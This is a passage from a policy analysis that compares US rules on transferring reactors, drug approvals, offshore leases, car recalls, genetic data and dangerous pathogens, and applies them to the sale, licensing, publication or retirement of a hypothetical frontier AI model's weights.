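- *Insurance.* The buyer needs cover for injuries and damage off the site, and for cleaning up the reactor after an accident.
- *Foreign control.* A half-British company, AmerGen, took over a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999. The NRC required its American half-owner to keep control of safety decisions and US citizens to make them.

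The NRC reviewed more than 115 transfer applications between 1999 and January 2020, so the need for approval has not stopped companies from buying and selling reactors. Most of the transfers were indirect, resulting from mergers and reorganisations higher up in the corporate group.

### Medicines

A company can sell an approved medicine without the regulator's consent, but the buyer has to adopt the seller's promises. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in ownership of an application* (2013), the seller writes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to confirm that it has transferred all its rights in the drug's application, the file that supports the approval. The buyer sends a signed application form and a letter. Staff at the FDA check that the letter does three things:

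- It commits the buyer to the "agreements, promises, and conditions" that the seller made in the application.
- It gives the date of the change.
- It confirms that the buyer has a complete copy of the application and the required records, or asks for a copy of the application from the FDA's files.

If the seller promised in its application to track patients' heart problems for five years but sold the drug after two, the buyer would have to complete the other three. The buyer could also get the application from the FDA if the seller had lost it. But this rule would not bind the buyer to an assurance the seller gave only in a press release.

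A similar rule for new tobacco products, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, is slightly stricter. The seller and the buyer must both sign a notice that the seller's "rights and responsibilities" now belong to the buyer.

### Offshore oil leases

Oil companies lease areas of seabed from the US government, and must plug the wells and remove the platforms when they finish. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management has to approve any sale of a lease. After approval, the seller stays liable for obligations that arose before it until somebody fulfils them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the effect of an assignment of a lease*. Under another section, the buyer must fix existing problems, plug the wells and restore the site.

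These duties overlap deliberately. A former offshore regulator explains in Bud's Offshore Energy's *revisions to decommissioning financial assurance regulations are well intended but important issues* (2026) that, under a 1997 rule, a company takes on the duty to remove a platform when it installs it. The company can therefore still have to pay for the removal after the platform has been sold four times.

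Without rules to prevent it, a large company could sell an exhausted oilfield to a firm that couldn't afford to close it. According to BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), large companies often transfer fields near the end of their lives to smaller, less experienced ones. More than 30 corporate bankruptcies have involved offshore lessees since 2009. Closing all the existing wells and platforms would cost an estimated $35 billion to $41 billion.

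BOEM can also require the current owner to provide security, such as a bond, but it has often waived this requirement. In 2015 federal auditors found that security covered less than 8% of an estimated $38.2 billion in closure costs. A 2024 rule would have required another $6.9 billion in security. In March 2026 BOEM proposed relaxing that rule, estimating that the change would reduce the burden on companies by $6.2 billion. Under the proposal, a financially weak owner would need no extra security if a former owner had a credit rating of at least BB−, which is below investment grade. BOEM does not appear to have issued a final rule.

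The proposal assumes that officials can make former owners pay, but doing so can take years. BOEM's sister agency, BSEE, can order former owners to do the closure work if later owners fail to do it. (The Interior Department merged the two agencies in July 2026, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).) In November 2020 BSEE issued such an order for a lease off California, and Devon Energy challenged the order (Devon Energy, 2024). Devon and two other former lessees argue that they had no closure obligations when the lease changed hands in 1991, six years before the rule. The appeal has lasted more than five years and has delayed the removal of two platforms, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. Before 1997, the government's own policy was not to hold sellers responsible for their buyers' failures.

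A legislature that wanted AI developers to stay liable after a sale could avoid this dispute by passing the rule before the sales took place.

### Recalls after the General Motors bankruptcy

General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. Forty days later, a new company in which the US Treasury held more than 60% took over most of the business, free of most claims against the old company. But the new company accepted fifteen kinds of liability, including for accidents after the sale and repairs under warranty, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2nd Circuit, 2016). State attorneys general negotiated another during the court hearing, for claims under state laws on persistently faulty cars. The sale agreement also made the new company responsible for recalling the old company's cars.

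In February 2014 the new company began recalling cars because their ignition switches could turn off while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The switch had never passed its tests, but the old company had approved it in 2002. Drivers sued, and the new company replied that the sale order barred many of their claims, including an estimated $7 billion to $10 billion for economic losses.

The drivers' case depended on how the old company had told them about the sale. Because the company knew about the fault or could reasonably have found out, it owed them individual notice, but it had only published notices in newspapers. The Second Circuit therefore held that the sale order couldn't bar their claims. The law firm Dechert's *General Motors* (2016) points out that the drivers won even though they couldn't name an objection that others hadn't already made.

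Federal law also covers recalls that no buyer takes on. The U.S. Code's *Recall obligations and bankruptcy of a manufacturer* keeps a carmaker's recall duties in force through bankruptcy and treats them as a priority claim by the government. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting bankruptcy petition* also requires the company to send the regulator a list of its recalls. But priority is worth little if secured lenders have first claim on everything, and a company that has sold its factories would struggle to repair cars. The new company's agreement to handle recalls was probably more useful to drivers.

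### Personal data in the 23andMe bankruptcy

When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers. In such a case, a privacy ombudsman advises the judge on the risks to customers and how to reduce them, but can't veto a sale.

More than two dozen states argued in court that 23andMe needed customers' consent to sell their genetic data. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder. The nonprofit promised to follow the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and set up a privacy advisory board. It also agreed to transfer the genetic data only to buyers that accepted its privacy terms.

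The process took about three months. It secured promises from the buyer without preventing the sale, and customers who did not trust any buyer could delete their data first.

### Dangerous pathogens

The rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins apply to whoever holds them. Each holder must register, which includes submitting information to the US Attorney General for a security risk assessment, under the Code of Federal Regulations. A transfer then works as follows, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*:

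1. The laboratories apply for authorisation to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or its agricultural counterpart. Even two registered laboratories need this, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Transfer Guidance* confirms.
2. The authorisation lasts 30 days. It lapses at once if the facts behind it change, for example if the recipient's registration changes.
3. The recipient confirms receipt within two business days. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must tell the agency immediately.
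4. Each laboratory keeps an inventory of where its stock came from, where it is stored, and who has moved it.
5. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss reports it immediately, even if they have already recovered the material.

For small amounts of some toxins, the sender, rather than the government, checks the recipient. The sender must record who the recipient is and why they have a legitimate need, and report any suspicious activity.

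Officials can exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence.

### Six devices, applied to Model M

Together, these regimes contain six devices that AI law could borrow. In the table, "licence" means a licence that gives the customer a copy of M's weights. The check on the recipient is the most relevant device for customers who use M only through an API.

| Device | Sale | Licence | Publication | Retirement |
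|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Fits | Fits, but slow if there are many customers | Fits best, because nobody can reverse it | Useful mainly before deletion |
| Written adoption of old promises | Fits | Fits for duties the customer can perform | Fails, because nobody signs | Lab A can confirm which promises continue |
| Continuing liability of the seller | Works for compensation, but not for monitoring | Same as a sale | Lab A can pay, but can't repair the copies | Fits while Lab A exists |
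| Money set aside | Fits, but the amount is hard to set | Fits, if the customer can afford it | Possible before release | Fits best |
| Register of holders | Fits | Fits | Fails once strangers have copies | Fits if M was never public |
| Check on the recipient | Fits | Fits | Fails | Needed only if someone else stores the weights |

#### Approval beforehand

A regulator with a power like the NRC's could refuse to let B take over M until B had hired a safety team and tested its filters. The power would also cover changes of control, so B couldn't avoid review by buying Lab A's shares. For licences, the regulator could approve Lab A's standard contract once instead of reviewing 300 hospitals separately.

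An AI regulator would find it difficult to decide what a model's buyer has to prove. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can use published standards for choosing and training a reactor's staff. There is no agreed equivalent for running a frontier model, so an AI regulator might approve a buyer mainly because it was large and well known.

#### Adopting old promises

The medicine rule would be the easiest of the six to copy. B would sign a letter adopting Lab A's frontier framework and any commitments Lab A had made to regulators about M, and would confirm that it had M's full test records. The law would have to forbid B from offering M until it had filed the letter. This would give B duties it doesn't have now, but not the skill to perform them.

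A drug's new owner can't freely rewrite the promises it has adopted, because major changes to an approved application need the FDA's agreement. The state laws give Lab A freedom to amend its framework. If B had the same freedom, it could weaken that framework much more easily than a drug's new owner could weaken its promises. A rule on adopting promises would therefore also need to limit changes to them.

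The FDA also keeps its own copy of a drug's application. If an AI regulator had to ask Lab A for M's records, it might find that Lab A had closed and nobody had kept them.

#### Keeping the seller liable

A former owner of an oil platform can send a ship and plug the well, but Lab A can't enter B's servers to monitor M unless B lets it in. Continuing liability could therefore make Lab A pay for harm after a sale, but it couldn't make it prevent the harm. It might still make Lab A choose its buyer more carefully.

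That incentive weakens after a resale. Suppose Lab A sells M to B, and B sells it to Company C, which dismisses the safety team. Lab A has no say in the second sale. Bud's Offshore Energy raises the same problem with oil leases. It suggests that regulators should refuse a resale until the former owner they intend to hold responsible has approved a funding agreement with the new owner. Applied to M, this rule would give Lab A a reason to check C's finances, but it would also let Lab A obstruct a sale to a competitor.

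#### Setting money aside

When Lab A retires M, it could put money in an independent fund to pay for guarding the weights, keeping the records and answering investigators. These costs are fairly predictable. At $2 million a year, for example, they would total $30 million over 15 years, before interest and inflation.

The right amount to set aside is much harder to estimate for harm than for closure. Offshore regulators estimate closure costs from what companies report they spent on similar work. They publish several estimates for each facility, including one with a 50% chance of covering the full cost and one with a 70% chance. Nobody has comparable figures for harm from frontier models, which might lead to no large claims in most years and a $1 billion claim in one. Insurance suits that kind of risk better than a fund does.

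The money also needs protection. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, BOEM once let a company withdraw money from a closure account for purposes the rules didn't allow. A fund for M should be out of reach of B and B's creditors.

#### Registers and checks on recipients

Unlike New York's disclosure statement, a register modelled on the pathogen rules would name B as M's buyer, so officials would know whom to warn if researchers later found a serious flaw in M. Carmakers can recall cars partly because states keep records of who owns them. B would also have to report a theft of M's weights immediately, even if no one had been hurt.

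A pathogen-style inventory that listed every copy of M would soon be useless, because Lab A may run M on hundreds of machines and copy the weights between them every day. It would be more practical to register each company that holds the weights and each site where it keeps them.

For licences, the government could check the recipient or leave the check to Lab A, as the toxin rules do for small amounts. A government check makes more sense for M, because the whole model fits in one file and there is no small, less dangerous quantity of it.

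A rule like the one on weakened strains could also cover modified models. Suppose Lab A removes dangerous biological knowledge from M and the regulator exempts that version. If B retrained it to restore the knowledge, the full rules would apply again, however little compute B had used. Officials can inspect a registered laboratory without warning, but they would have trouble detecting an unregistered firm retraining a model on rented computers.

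#### Retirement certificates

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a reactor owner that decides to shut a plant permanently must also certify this to the NRC in writing within 30 days, and certify again once it has permanently removed the fuel. Lab A could similarly certify that it had stopped offering M, list the companies that still held copies, and certify any deletion. Deletion would be harder to verify than fuel removal, because an inspector can see that a reactor is empty but can't be sure that nobody has kept another copy of M.

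According to RAPS's *Postapproval Changes for Drugs*, the FDA withdraws a drug's approval at the owner's request if the drug is no longer on sale. It does not use this route if certain other grounds for withdrawal apply, such as evidence that the drug is unsafe. A similar rule would stop Lab A from describing M's withdrawal as routine if it had found a dangerous fault.

### What copying changes

Selling a reactor replaces one operator with another, but if Lab A sells model M to B, both could have working copies. The regulator would then have to approve B as an additional holder and decide what to do about Lab A's copy. Lab A could delete it, or keep it offline as evidence and continue to guard it.

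Each extra holder also adds a chance of theft. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of ten holders does so is about 4.9%:

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 0.049

A regulator that approved every qualified buyer individually could miss this growing total. It might need to limit the number of holders for the most dangerous models.

Some of the comparisons are still useful even though weights can be copied, because pathogens reproduce and a company can copy genetic data as easily as weights. The pathogen rules make every holder responsible for its own stock, and the 23andMe sale relied on promises from a known buyer. Both methods could work for M as long as only known companies have the weights.

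These transfer rules stop working once Lab A publishes M, because it can't name the people who download the model and most of them would never register. Similarly, the pathogen rules cover physical genetic material that can produce a listed virus, but not a published description of the virus's genetic sequence. A regulator therefore has to use most of its influence before a public model is released. It could require Lab A, the one company it can certainly identify, to get approval, test the model and carry insurance.

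### What the rules would cost

A struggling lab may not be able to wait for approval. If Lab A loses $100 million a month, it will lose $600 million during a six-month review. Its staff may also leave, taking much of what they know about M with them. A regulator could reduce the damage by letting B take over provisionally, on condition that Lab A's safety team stayed and B didn't release the weights.

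The rules could also discourage a rescue, because few companies would bid for Lab A if they had to adopt all its promises, repair every fault and pay every old claim. General Motors had about 240,000 employees, and protecting the new company from old debts helped keep the business going. But people with faulty cars bore some of the losses. The compromise made the new company responsible for recalls and future accidents while leaving many older debts with the old company. An AI rule could similarly require B to take on M's monitoring and incident reports, but not every claim from before the sale.

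Financial tests favour large companies. Talos Energy, an offshore oil producer, told BOEM that the 2024 security rule "would significantly reduce the capital available to the affected small businesses". If only five companies could pass a financial test to buy M, the test would strengthen companies that already dominate the AI industry. They might also buy a rival's model cheaply because nobody else could bid.

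Offshore experience suggests that weak financial tests also have a cost. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, the US government has now paid to close some offshore facilities for the first time. A leading AI lab could sell a model it no longer wants to a small company that runs it cheaply, as happens with old oilfields. A small buyer could meet a financial test through insurance or a guarantee from a larger company, but letting it skip the test would leave the public to bear the risk.

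### Proposals for AI

The proposals below would each apply one of these mechanisms to AI, though none was designed mainly for the sale of a model.

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of large AI models. President Biden's executive order that October was a step towards one. It told the government to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected the weights and who owned and possessed them. Lab A would probably have had to report B's purchase of M, but B, which had never trained a model, might not have had to report anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hacker and Holweg's proposed database of models and modifications, and Williams and colleagues' plan to register some modifiers, would bring back parts of the idea.

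In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. A developer's licence wouldn't automatically cover another company that acquired its model's weights. Congress would have to decide whether the licence could transfer with the weights, as a reactor licence can with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's consent, or whether the new holder would have to apply for its own.

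*Checks on recipients.* Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. The checks would mainly cover companies training new models, not a buyer like B that only runs M or fine-tunes it lightly. A check designed for transfers would have to apply when B received the weights, however little computing power B planned to use.
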